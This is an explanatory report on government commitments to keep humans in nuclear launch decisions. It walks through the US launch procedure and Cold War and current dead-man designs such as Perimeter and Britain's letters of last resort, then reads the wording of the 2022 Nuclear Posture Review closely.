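# Official commitments to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions

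## How a nuclear launch is decided and where people take part

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a government orders, launches or holds back nuclear weapons. Since 2022 several governments have promised that humans will keep control of it. The United States made this promise with Britain and France in August 2022, repeated it alone that October, and affirmed a shorter version with China in 2024. Congress has also written a related policy into law. What these promises cover depends partly on what people do in a launch today. This section uses the American procedure as its example because officials and outside analysts have described it in some detail.

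### From first warning to launch

If Russia fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the launches and radars would track the missiles in flight. These satellites and radars are among perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing by Congress's research staff. The warning network compares satellite data with radar data because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so a fault that affects one will probably not affect the other.

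People become involved at the next stage, which *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, describes. Automated displays show the event, and officers confirm it by voice with the crews at the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, then judges whether the warning is valid. The assessment that reaches the President therefore includes the commander's own judgment of what the sensors detected.

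An emergency conference then links the President with the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. The head of Strategic Command (StratCom), which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher and co-founder of Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, wrote in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that during exercises and real missile scares of the previous decade, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. He added that sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving only the President and the head of StratCom.

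A military aide stays close to the President with the "football", a satchel that holds the war plans and a one-page summary of the main options. The President picks an option, or declines to. To prove the order is genuine, the President gives a code from a card known as the "biscuit". Officers in the Pentagon's war room check the code, then write and send the launch order, which Blair describes as shorter than a tweet. The order names the war plan and the time to begin, and it carries one code that unlocks the weapons and another that must match a code in the launch crew's safe. If the codes match, the crew works through its checklist and fires. A two-person rule prevents any crew member from launching alone.

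The table divides each step between machines and people. The times are Blair's, for a retaliation carried out as fast as the procedure allows.

| Step | What machines do | What a person must do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect and track missiles, combine the data, fill the displays | Confirm with sensor sites; judge whether it is an attack | 3 minutes for a first assessment |
| Briefing | Carry the conference call | Explain the options to the President | As little as 30 seconds |
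| Decision | Nothing | Choose an option or decline | 6 minutes or less |
| Order | Carry the coded message | Check the President's code, write the order, send it | A couple of minutes |
| Launch | Hold the weapons locked until the right code goes in | Match the codes and complete the checklist | A little over a minute for crews of silo-based missiles |

Machines have the main role in the first row, but from the briefing onward they mostly carry messages and keep locks shut. The sequence stops if any of the people in the third column does nothing.

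### Flight times and launch under attack

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a long-range missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the coast in perhaps half that. Blair estimates that the silo-based missiles, as many as 400 of them, would depart under five minutes after the President's order. With the three minutes of assessment, the half-minute briefing and the six minutes of deliberation, the total is about fourteen and a half minutes. That leaves some fifteen minutes to spare if the missile comes from Russia, part of which is spent detecting the launch and getting the President to a secure phone, and almost none if it comes from a submarine. Other analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the President less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide, a slightly looser limit than Blair's.

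Planners designed the launch protocol to be fast. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly that it dates from the early 1960s, when ballistic missiles had cut the warning of an attack to minutes and planners concluded that the country had to respond before those missiles destroyed its command and control.

That reasoning leads to launch under attack, in which the President orders retaliation while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Accounts differ on how much the United States relies on launch under attack. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear strategy, says the country keeps the capability but does not rely on it. It adds that US forces can withstand a first strike and that, in the most plausible scenarios, the President would have time for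 full deliberation. Blair, by contrast, quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that at the operational level the idea of absorbing the first wave "was never accepted". Blair also found that "jamming", officers' term for pressing the President to approve a launch quickly, persisted in exercises.

These accounts are partly compatible, since the Department describes what the forces could survive and Blair describes what the staff rehearses. Blair also wrote in 2018, while campaigning to scrap the silo-based missiles, so his account of the exercises may be dated or one-sided. But both sides agree that submarines at sea can wait for orders, for months if necessary.

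An attack may leave no one alive who is entitled to give the launch order. John Harvey's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2024) lists lasting control of the surviving forces as one of the American system's four functions, and the United States has pursued it by keeping more people in more places. StratCom has its own command center in Nebraska. A converted Boeing 747 stands ready to take off within minutes, and Blair notes that it carries all the codes needed to issue a launch order. A second type of aircraft, the E-6B, can launch the silo-based missiles if their ground crews cannot. Another way to address the same risk is a dead-man design, which permits launch if the people in charge fall silent or contact with them is lost. No surviving person would need to give the order, and some versions would not need anyone at all.

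### The President's sole authority

Only the President may order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no one else has to agree. The Congressional Research Service traces this authority to the President's constitutional role as commander in chief and adds that neither the military nor Congress can overrule an order. *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), found that no statute limited this authority. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. Blair says the Secretary of Defense does not have to confirm the order, though many people believe otherwise. In principle, officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed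 order more often than to refusal.

Sole authority has not always meant that a President had to give an order at the time of a launch. According to Blair, Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive permission in advance to release nuclear weapons, and the government rolled this back only at the end of the Cold War. Such permission is a standing authorization, which takes effect if stated conditions are met. A lawyer could describe a launch under it as a decision the President had made in advance.

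The President uses a card to prove identity to the war room, but the codes that the crews check belong to the war room and its alternates. When those codes match, Blair writes, the crews assume that the order came from the President. Strictly, the match shows only that the message came from somewhere that holds the codes. The law and the conduct of the officers between the President and the crews guarantee that the President made the decision, and the crews cannot independently check this.

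### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Most of the promises use or echo the phrase "human in the loop", which comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, gives a definition that the Department of Defense adopted in 2012. Under that definition, a person is in the loop if the weapon system requires a human operator to select and authorize specific targets. A person on the loop can stop an automated action, but the action does not wait for that person. If nobody is in or on the loop, the system is fully automated and people are out of the loop.

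Rent payments show the difference between a person being in, on and out of the loop. If the bank pays only after the tenant presses a button each month, the tenant is in the loop. If the bank sends a notice on the 25th and pays on the 1st unless the tenant cancels, the tenant is on the loop. If it pays without notice and offers no way to cancel, the tenant is out of the loop. If the tenant falls into a coma, the payments stop under the first arrangement but continue under the other two.

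For the launch sequence, the test is what happens at each step if the responsible person does nothing. Under the published American procedure, there is no launch if the President does nothing, if the crew does nothing, or if the war room does nothing and no alternate command center takes over. The 2012 definition does not settle every nuclear case, though. It was written for an operator choosing targets, whereas a nuclear launch involves many people and the targets come from plans that staffs wrote long before. The Arms Control Association finds that the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions for their own use of the phrase.

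Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee a good decision. NTI (2025) reported a concern among its science advisers that the human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can corrupt the information that person relies on. A dead-man design raises the more basic question of whether anyone has to make a decision at all.

### Artificial intelligence and older automation

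Some of the commitments mention only artificial intelligence, so they may not cover other kinds of automation. The term has no sharp boundary, but in the current debate it mostly means software that has learned from data how to classify, predict or recommend. Older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as acting when a timer runs out or sounding an alarm when a signal passes a threshold.

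The older kind can cause false alarms. On 5 October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up its own signals reflected from the moon as it rose over Norway, and its computer generated a warning of a Soviet missile attack with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. This account comes from a journal article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, as reported by the Russian-language outlet RTVI in *Американский Think Tank*. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at night saying that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. He was about to wake the President when a third call ended the alarm, which Blair attributes to a defective computer chip. People caught the error in both cases, and neither case involved anything resembling modern AI.

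*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated. Erin Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that most upgrades now under way replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She names planning systems, the merging of intelligence data, and early warning as the likely exceptions. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, also expects AI to arrive first in warning sensors and decision-support tools. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI in nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" for now to the Pentagon's use of AI in planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It reports some continuing progress, for example in the cybersecurity of nuclear communications.

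All of this concerns the upper rows of the table, while a machine that launches when people stop communicating would belong in the lower rows. Such a machine could be built without AI, using a clock, a radio receiver and a few blast or radiation sensors. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system with Cold War technology. A commitment that restricts only AI may therefore not cover such a machine.

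### Four kinds of commitment

The promises also differ in how strongly they bind a government. The weakest legally are those made in a policy document, in which the executive branch states what it does or intends to do, such as the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review with its pledge to keep a human "in the loop". Officials follow such a document as long as their superiors want them to, and a President can replace it without asking Congress. Its status can also become unclear without a formal repeal. In March 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told senators that he planned no new posture review because the 2018 one was sufficient, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). His explanation passed over the 2022 review, although the same administration repeated the human-in-the-loop pledge two months later.

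In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a joint political statement, in which two or more governments declare the same position. The risk of embarrassment before the others gives each government a reason to keep such a commitment, but abandoning it breaks no treaty. The Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle of human control into practice or enforce it.

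Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 (the NDAA, the yearly law that sets defense policy) states that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards. One of them is the principle that carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions", meaning that a person has to act for it to happen. Because this statement of policy is part of a statute, a new administration cannot delete it by issuing a new document. But it only declares an aim and does not by itself make any act unlawful.

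A statutory ban prohibits an act outright or, more often in defense matters, prohibits spending money on it. Members of Congress have introduced bills of both types to restrict a President's first use of nuclear weapons, but Dumbacher thinks they are unlikely to advance in the current political climate. A ban would also face a constitutional argument. Blair considers it debatable whether Congress may dictate the chain of command to a commander in chief, and he points to its power over the budget as a more reliable means of influence.

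A commitment's legal force doesn't determine whether its wording covers a dead-man system. A ban with penalties could miss such a system if it mentions only AI, while a political statement that no court would enforce might clearly exclude one. People build a dead-man system and choose its launch conditions, and a leader may switch it on in a crisis. But the launch can then go ahead because the people in charge do nothing, so it is unclear whether a promise of human control forbids such a system.

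## Launch designs that act on silence, and five questions to put to a commitment

The name "dead-man" comes from a handle in a train cab. If the driver collapses and lets go of it, the brakes come on. A dead-man design for nuclear weapons works the other way round, because the collapse of the people in charge lets the launch go ahead. Such designs differ in how much they leave to the people who are still alive, and a promise of human control may rule out one and allow another. Four designs cover the main possibilities:

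- Design A (automatic): people arm the system in a crisis. It later launches by itself if it loses contact with them and its sensors report nuclear explosions.
- Design B (last crew): the triggers are the same as in Design A, but nothing launches until a surviving crew acts.
- Design C (sealed orders): a commander who loses contact with the government opens orders that someone wrote earlier, and follows them.
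- Design D (veto window): after a warning, a machine proceeds to launch unless a person cancels within a set time.

The Soviet Perimeter system is either Design A or Design B, depending on which account is right. Britain uses Design C. Design D is a thought experiment, but it is the clearest example of a person being only on the loop.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that a surprise strike would kill them before they could order a reply. American presidents, who had the same fear, gave senior officers advance permission to launch. Blair (2014) writes that Soviet political culture kept control at the top, so the leadership dug deep bunkers and automated retaliation instead. Nikita Khrushchev had already remarked in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically". Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

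The details became public through Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed key parts of what they told him. In his account a launch has five steps:

1. In a crisis the general staff, the top military command, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in a bunker some 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to work on its own.
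2. Equipment at the station monitors the link to the general staff and watches for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and the sensors detect explosions, the equipment composes a launch order, complete with unlock codes, and transmits it through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets at those sites, which carry radio transmitters, record the order and launch themselves.
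5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the country. The missiles fire without any help from their local crews.

The Soviet military rehearsed this sequence on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad armed the station, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a second missile, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart. The exercise is good evidence that the chain of radios and rockets worked, but the tracking data could not show what the people at the station had to do.

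Blair gives those people a small part, writing that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the Cold War arms race, gives them a larger one. In a passage that the defense news site Warrior Maven quotes, leaders who feared an attack gave a "permission sanction", and duty officers hurried to hardened concrete globes deep underground. The officers could then launch the command rockets if the permission had come in advance, there was seismic evidence of nuclear strikes, and all communications were gone.

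Hoffman's version is Design B, because nothing launches if the officers in the globe do nothing. Blair's version is also Design B if the station could not transmit until the team had finished its procedures, although the crew then performs a task and has little to decide. If the station could transmit without the team, his version is Design A. Later descriptions don't always make clear which design is meant. RAND, an American research institute, calls the system automated and says it allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Both designs allow that, since duty officers in a bunker are not national leaders.

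Hoffman also reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, in which computers alone would have ordered the launch, but decided to keep the duty officers. This fits West Hawaii Today's description of Perimeter as "partially automatic" in its article on Colonel Valery Yarynich, the Soviet officer assigned to perfect the system. On balance the evidence favors Design B, though it is thinner than the number of accounts suggests because Yarynich was a source for several of them. When Blair's article appeared, The Independent reported that other specialists found his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. No outsider has inspected the system since.

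Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to avoid a mistaken launch. He told Thompson (2009) that leaders who saw an ambiguous radar signal could switch the system on and wait. If the signal turned out to be geese, Perimeter would stand down, and explosions on Soviet soil are much easier to confirm than launches on another continent. The argument is good if Perimeter replaced launch on warning. But Blair notes that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning too, so its leaders kept the riskier option alongside the safer one. Perimeter could also make mistakes, and RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war, along with a false alarm from early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

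Russian officials have said little about how the present version works. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 2018 that Perimeter was functioning and that Russia had even improved it. Warrior Maven found it unclear what he meant by either word. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the "Dead Hand" while quarrelling with Donald Trump on social media, and Trump responded by announcing that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Neither Russian's remark shows whether a crew still has to act. It is also unclear how much Russia relies on the system. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian arms, told Thompson that it had become "just another cog in the machine".

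### Orders from someone who may be dead

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters telling the commanders of the country's four missile submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. Each letter is kept in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that such an attack has happened. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The prime minister's options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use their own judgment, or place the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

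These letters of last resort are the clearest case of Design C. Silence from London leads the commander to open the safe and read the letter, but does not itself cause a launch. The letter may forbid a launch, and if it orders one, the crew still has to carry it out. But the prime minister makes the decision in the first days in office, without knowing who would attack or why, and can't change it after the attack. The arrangement needs no computer, so a promise about artificial intelligence, such as the one in Britain's own policy, does not restrict it.

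President Eisenhower's advance authorizations left more to the commander. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published the instructions after an eight-year effort to get them released. Based on an authorization Eisenhower signed in May 1957, they allowed certain top commanders, including the heads of the bomber force and of US forces in Europe, to use nuclear weapons when there was no time or no way to reach the President. The triggers included a missile fired by a submarine, a nuclear attack on the United States, and a major assault, nuclear or not, on important American forces abroad. Burr concludes that if Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own authority.

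Eisenhower edited the drafts himself. He wanted wording that would keep anyone from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody. The permission lasted only until the commander could communicate with the President or with someone empowered to act in the President's place.

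The instructions closely resemble Design C, but the commander already knew their contents, and they gave him permission instead of an order. They were a standing authorization that left the decision in an emergency to the general. Later versions left less room for judgment. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, holds a record of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968. It shows that the orders then in force called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack, even if China had taken no part. People would have carried out every step of this plan, but it was about as rigid as a machine. According to the Archive, President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the situation "dangerous", and Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against one country alone.

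It is uncertain when these authorizations ended, or whether all of them did. Blair assumed in 1993 that they were still in effect, but later wrote that the government had rolled them back at the end of the Cold War. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed.

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

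In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces that comes closer than any other public text to announcing a dead-man design. If an attack by hostile forces puts the command system "in danger", the law requires that a nuclear strike "be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* says the clause was new and interprets it as a warning against a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. The clause's trigger is broader than that of Perimeter, which Blair and Hoffman describe as waiting for nuclear explosions and a broken link. As worded, it would apply even to a conventional attack that endangers the command system.

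Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defense researcher, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that it probably means a system like Perimeter, which he understands to be automatic. He thinks reading the clause as delegating authority to anyone goes too far. On his reading, the clause partly describes a system that North Korea does not have yet. He says everything depends on the country's technology, and he expects it to try to build such a system in the long term.

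*Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, takes the word less literally. It points to another clause, under which a command organization appointed by Kim assists him "in the whole course" from decision to execution, and concludes that humans remain in the loop. It considers the most likely arrangement to be an order that Kim prepares in advance and surviving officers transmit without reviewing, which would be Design C. It adds that Kim might prefer this because naming a successor who could give the order would create a rival, and giving generals conditional authority would require a trust in them that he has not shown. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the analyst Ankit Panda offers a third reading, that the wording may mean a senior official would authorize the strike if Kim died.

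North Korea's constitutional revision of March 2026 has added to the confusion. South Korea released a text in May, and North Korea posted its own in November (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). The new Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority over their use to the state's nuclear command organization. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the country's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it very likely that nothing has changed in practice, because the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority. That is hard to reconcile with 38 North's own 2022 analysis, which found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor.

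News reports in May 2026 also presented an automatic strike after Kim's death as a new rule. The words Fox News quoted are nearly identical to the 2022 clause, and the Institute's translation of Article 89 contains no such rule. It remains unclear whether the parliament also amended the 2022 law. Article 89 gives Kim an option, but if a strike kills him before he uses it, the command organization gains nothing from it. The automatic clause covers that situation. The text as a whole is therefore compatible with Designs A and C and with a standing authorization, and only someone who knows the actual procedures could say which of them North Korea has.

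### A veto window on a fifteen-minute clock

Silence matters in Designs A to C because the leaders may be dead, whereas the machine in Design D launches unless someone cancels, even if the leaders are alive. Suppose an enemy submarine fires a missile that will arrive in 15 minutes, and people have ten minutes to cancel the launch by the defender's machine. The times below for the human steps are those Blair gives for the American procedure.

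| Minute | What happens | If people do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The submarine fires | |
| 2 | Sensors report a launch; the machine starts its clock and alerts the command | The clock keeps running |
| 5 | Officers finish a first assessment | The clock keeps running |
| 5½ | The President has heard a 30-second briefing | The clock keeps running |
| 12 | The veto window closes | The machine orders the launch |
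| 15 | The enemy missile arrives | |

Under Design D, the President has six and a half minutes to think, slightly more than the six that Blair allows for under the present procedure, so the design need not hurry anyone. But a President who is still undecided at minute 12 starts a nuclear war under Design D, because the launch no longer requires a decision.

The last three minutes are also too short for the current launch process. Silo-based missiles now need almost five minutes to depart after the President's order, so an order at minute 12 would launch them at about minute 17, after the enemy missile has landed. To launch them before impact, the machine would have to take over work that people now do in the war room and launch crews. A veto window this close to impact therefore tends to remove people from the later steps as well as from the decision.

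When the warning is false, the veto may fail because the alert doesn't reach the President, the President can't tell whether it is real, or the cancellation doesn't get back to the machine. For any given period, the risk of an accidental war is roughly the chance of a false warning multiplied by the chance that nobody cancels the launch in time. In the ordinary procedure, the second factor is the chance that a President wrongly orders a launch. The false alarm of 2,200 Soviet missiles under President Carter ended with a telephone call. Under Design D, somebody would have had to make that call and cancel the launch before the window closed.

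Officials doubted the warning systems even when a President had to decide how to respond. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued against launching missiles quickly on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2019) published. Sensors have improved since then, but his objection applies more strongly to a machine that treats a missing reply as approval.

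### Five questions

With these designs in hand, a reader can test any promise of human control by asking the same five questions of it.

1. Does the text cover this kind of machine?
2. Which stage does it govern: informing, deciding, executing or ending?
3. Must a person act at the time, or is earlier permission enough?
4. Whom does it bind, and how firmly?
5. Does it allow exceptions?

The first question is what the commitment covers. A promise that mentions only artificial intelligence may not cover a machine as old as Perimeter. One about "autonomous systems" would probably cover Designs A and D, but it might not cover Design B, where a crew takes the last step. Only a promise about nuclear decisions, whatever equipment is involved, clearly covers the British letters. A government can therefore keep some form of automation by choosing its terms carefully, and outsiders may not notice until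 they compare those terms with a particular machine.

Stages matter because a commitment may cover one and leave out the others. Informing covers the sensors and the assessment that reaches the leader, deciding is the choice to launch or not, executing runs from the order to the firing of the missiles, and ending means stopping a nuclear war that has begun. A government that promises only that a human will make the decision could still let a machine transmit the order and fire the missiles, as Perimeter's command rockets were built to do. A promise that covers only execution would still allow a machine to order the launch, as long as a human crew turned the keys.

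How a war would end gets the least attention, and dead-man designs handle it badly. Once Perimeter's rockets were in the air, the missiles would have fired in one massive salvo, and the system was meant for a situation in which no leader was left to negotiate. 38 North made a similar point about North Korea in 2022, arguing that an automatic order suits only an attack meant to cause maximum destruction, with little regard for what follows. A line of succession would leave someone able to end the war. Eisenhower's instructions partly met this concern, because a commander's authority lapsed as soon as a surviving leader could be reached.

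The fourth question is what legal force the commitment has and who inside the government must obey it. A rule for the defense department may leave the President free to order an exception, and a limit on one year's budget may lapse with that budget. In North Korea, the nuclear law would have to restrain the same person who controls the parliament that passed it. A promise by one country also does not bind an ally that shares its targets or its bases.

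Exceptions matter especially here because dead-man designs operate only in exceptional conditions. A ban that the government can waive "in an emergency", or that applies only while communications work, would not restrict Designs A, B and C in the situations they are meant for. An exception for tests or for defensive systems does less harm, provided that the text defines both. A commitment that lists no exceptions is not always reassuring either, because a government may hold that an unwritten power to defend the country overrides its promise.

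### Why the third question usually decides

A government that operated any of the four designs could truthfully claim that humans had decided, because people arm the system, write the letters or set the clock. The claim fails only if the promise requires somebody to act after the warning, explosion or loss of contact that starts the sequence.

The table shows whether each design would keep an invented promise, "A human will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons," under three readings of that sentence. These verdicts are interpretations of its wording, and no court or government has ruled on it.

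| What the promise requires | Design A | Design B | Design C | Design D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier permission is enough | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Some person must act at the time | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| The head of government must decide at the time | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

The same words can thus permit all four designs or none of them, depending on timing and on whose act counts. If the text does not cover the machine, the scope question settles the case before those two arise. Legal force and exceptions determine how strong a prohibition is, but they do not create one.

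A promise that requires a human decision for every launch rules out Design D, because the design can launch without one. A defender might argue that a President who sees the alert, thinks for six minutes and deliberately leaves the button alone has made a decision, and on that occasion this may be true. But the machine would launch in the same way if the President were asleep, unconscious or waiting for a better telephone line, and it cannot distinguish these cases.

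Most disputes are likely to arise over the middle row, because any person's act satisfies it. A submarine captain who reads a dead prime minister's letter and fires has acted, and so has an officer in a concrete globe who launches the command rockets. It is less certain that either has decided anything. The captain may have done exactly what the letter ordered, and Blair's small team may have only completed a procedure. Advocates of meaningful human control, a standard that requires real control rather than a formality, would want to know whether the officer had reliable information, enough time and the freedom to refuse. Wording that requires only a human action doesn't address those points, and it permits Perimeter if Hoffman is right about the crew.

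## The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review and American policy since

The Department of Defense states on page 13 of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that "in all cases" the United States will keep a human "in the loop". This applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on whether to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment is broad, since it names no technology and allows no exceptions. Whether it forbids a dead-man design depends mostly on what "executing" means and on when the President has to decide.

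### What surrounds the sentence

The Department of Defense published the review on 27 October 2022, in one document with the National Defense Strategy and the Missile Defense Review. The commitment to keep humans in nuclear launch decisions closes a paragraph about unintended escalation, which the review says could result from accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The paragraph first offers reassurance that silo-based missiles are on daily alert but not on a "hair trigger", that several layers of control guard against a launch based on wrong information, and that overlapping sensors help give the President time to consider. It then says the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces can withstand an initial attack. The commitment was easy to overlook, and the Congressional Research Service left it out of its summary that December.

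The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review thus presents human control as a protection against mistakes. The paragraph does not mention artificial intelligence or discuss what happens if the President dies in the attack. But the review's position on launch under attack counts against one dead-man design and in favor of three others. A country that doesn't need to launch before the enemy's missiles land has little use for a veto window (Design D), whose main attraction is speed. But a country prepared to absorb the first attack needs some way to retaliate afterward, when the President may be dead, and Designs A, B and C all address that problem.

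The review's own solution is sturdier communications. It says command and control must work "during and following" an attack, and the planned improvements include protection against cyber attack and electromagnetic pulse, better command posts and links, and "advanced decision support technology". They do not include an automatic launcher. This omission is some evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but it does not prohibit such a system.

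### The wording, phrase by phrase

"In all cases" is the strongest phrase. It makes no distinction between a first strike and retaliation, or between a crisis in which communications work and one in which they fail. Because it comes right after a statement about riding out an attack, it would be odd to read it as lapsing once an attack has happened.

The 2022 review says the United States "will maintain" a human in the loop. "Maintain" implies that a human was already in the loop, so the government was claiming that its existing procedures complied. If any of the Cold War's advance permissions were still in force that year, the drafters presumably considered them compatible with the commitment. Nobody outside the government knows whether any were, but the wording is a reason to doubt that the drafters meant to exclude every launch that lacks a new presidential order.

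The Department put "in the loop" in quotation marks and did not define it. The phrase usually means that the process has to wait for a person. The Department promised only "a human", so any one person would satisfy the commitment, even someone who is not senior, well informed or free to refuse.

The word "all" in the review's commitment requires a person for each critical action, not just one somewhere in the sequence. But "critical" can narrow that requirement, because the government decides which actions count and the review doesn't list them. Satellites detect missile launches without human help, so either automated detection is not a critical action or the officers who confirm it afterward count as the human involvement. Scharre and Depp wrote in 2026 that much work remained to be done on the American commitment to human control, and a list of critical actions would be a reasonable place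 to start.

The difficulty already arises in practice with "informing". Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is likely to be a missile. Such a filter could spare operators many false alarms, and Agahi stresses that people still interpret what the warning systems report. But if a filter discarded some tracks before any operator saw them, nobody further along could correct its mistakes. Discarding the track of a real missile seems to be an action critical to informing the President, so a strict reading of the sentence would require a person to check the rejected tracks as well.

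The commitment also leaves unclear how early "informing" begins. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that reassurances about a human in the loop draw attention away from "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before they take off. According to the magazine, the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict these launches. The commitment covers a prediction that goes to a President weighing nuclear use, but not one that leads only to a conventional or cyber attack on the enemy's launchers, even though that attack might start a nuclear war.

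"Executing" has a more settled meaning. The review lists "receiving and executing Presidential orders" as one of five functions of nuclear command and control. Execution therefore comes after the order and includes transmitting it and the work of the launch crews.

The sentence covers what comes before and after the decision but doesn't mention making it, taking for granted that the President decides. The promise could therefore be read as not applying if a machine launched without any presidential decision, since there would be no decision to execute. It is hard to believe the Department meant this. Only the President may order nuclear use, so such a launch would break that rule regardless of the Posture Review. "The President" presumably includes a successor who has lawfully taken over the office, but it doesn't include a general or a submarine captain.

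### Is arming the machine enough?

Suppose the United States built Design A. In a crisis, officers brief the President, who orders them to arm the system, and one of them turns the switch. Hours later, the link to the leadership fails, sensors report nuclear explosions, and the system launches.

A permissive reading of the sentence would allow this. People informed the President, the President decided to launch if certain conditions were met, and an officer executed the decision by arming the device. A defender could add that every missile flies to its target on its own once its crew has turned the keys, and nobody thinks the Posture Review requires a human to steer it.

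The comparison with a missile in flight is a good one, except for an important difference in timing. When a crew turns its keys, the facts that justify the launch are already known. An officer arms Design A before the attack has happened, and the machine must later determine whether it has. On a strict reading, the machine's determination, its transmission of the order and the firing of the missiles are all actions critical to executing the decision, so each needs a person at the time. Design A fails on this reading because it has no person at any of these steps, and Design D fails for the same reason.

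The word "informing" supports the same reading. Sensors that report explosions to a machine do not inform the President, and nobody can inform a decision that the President has already made. The sentence seems to describe a warning that arrives before the decision. The permissive reader can reply that officers informed the President before the arming, but they could not say then whether the country had been attacked, which is what the President would most need to know. However, this argument may exclude too much. Any presidential decision in Designs B and C also comes before the attack, so the same reasoning would rule out the last crew and the sealed orders. The verb "maintain" and the American history of advance permissions make it doubtful that the Department intended to rule those out.

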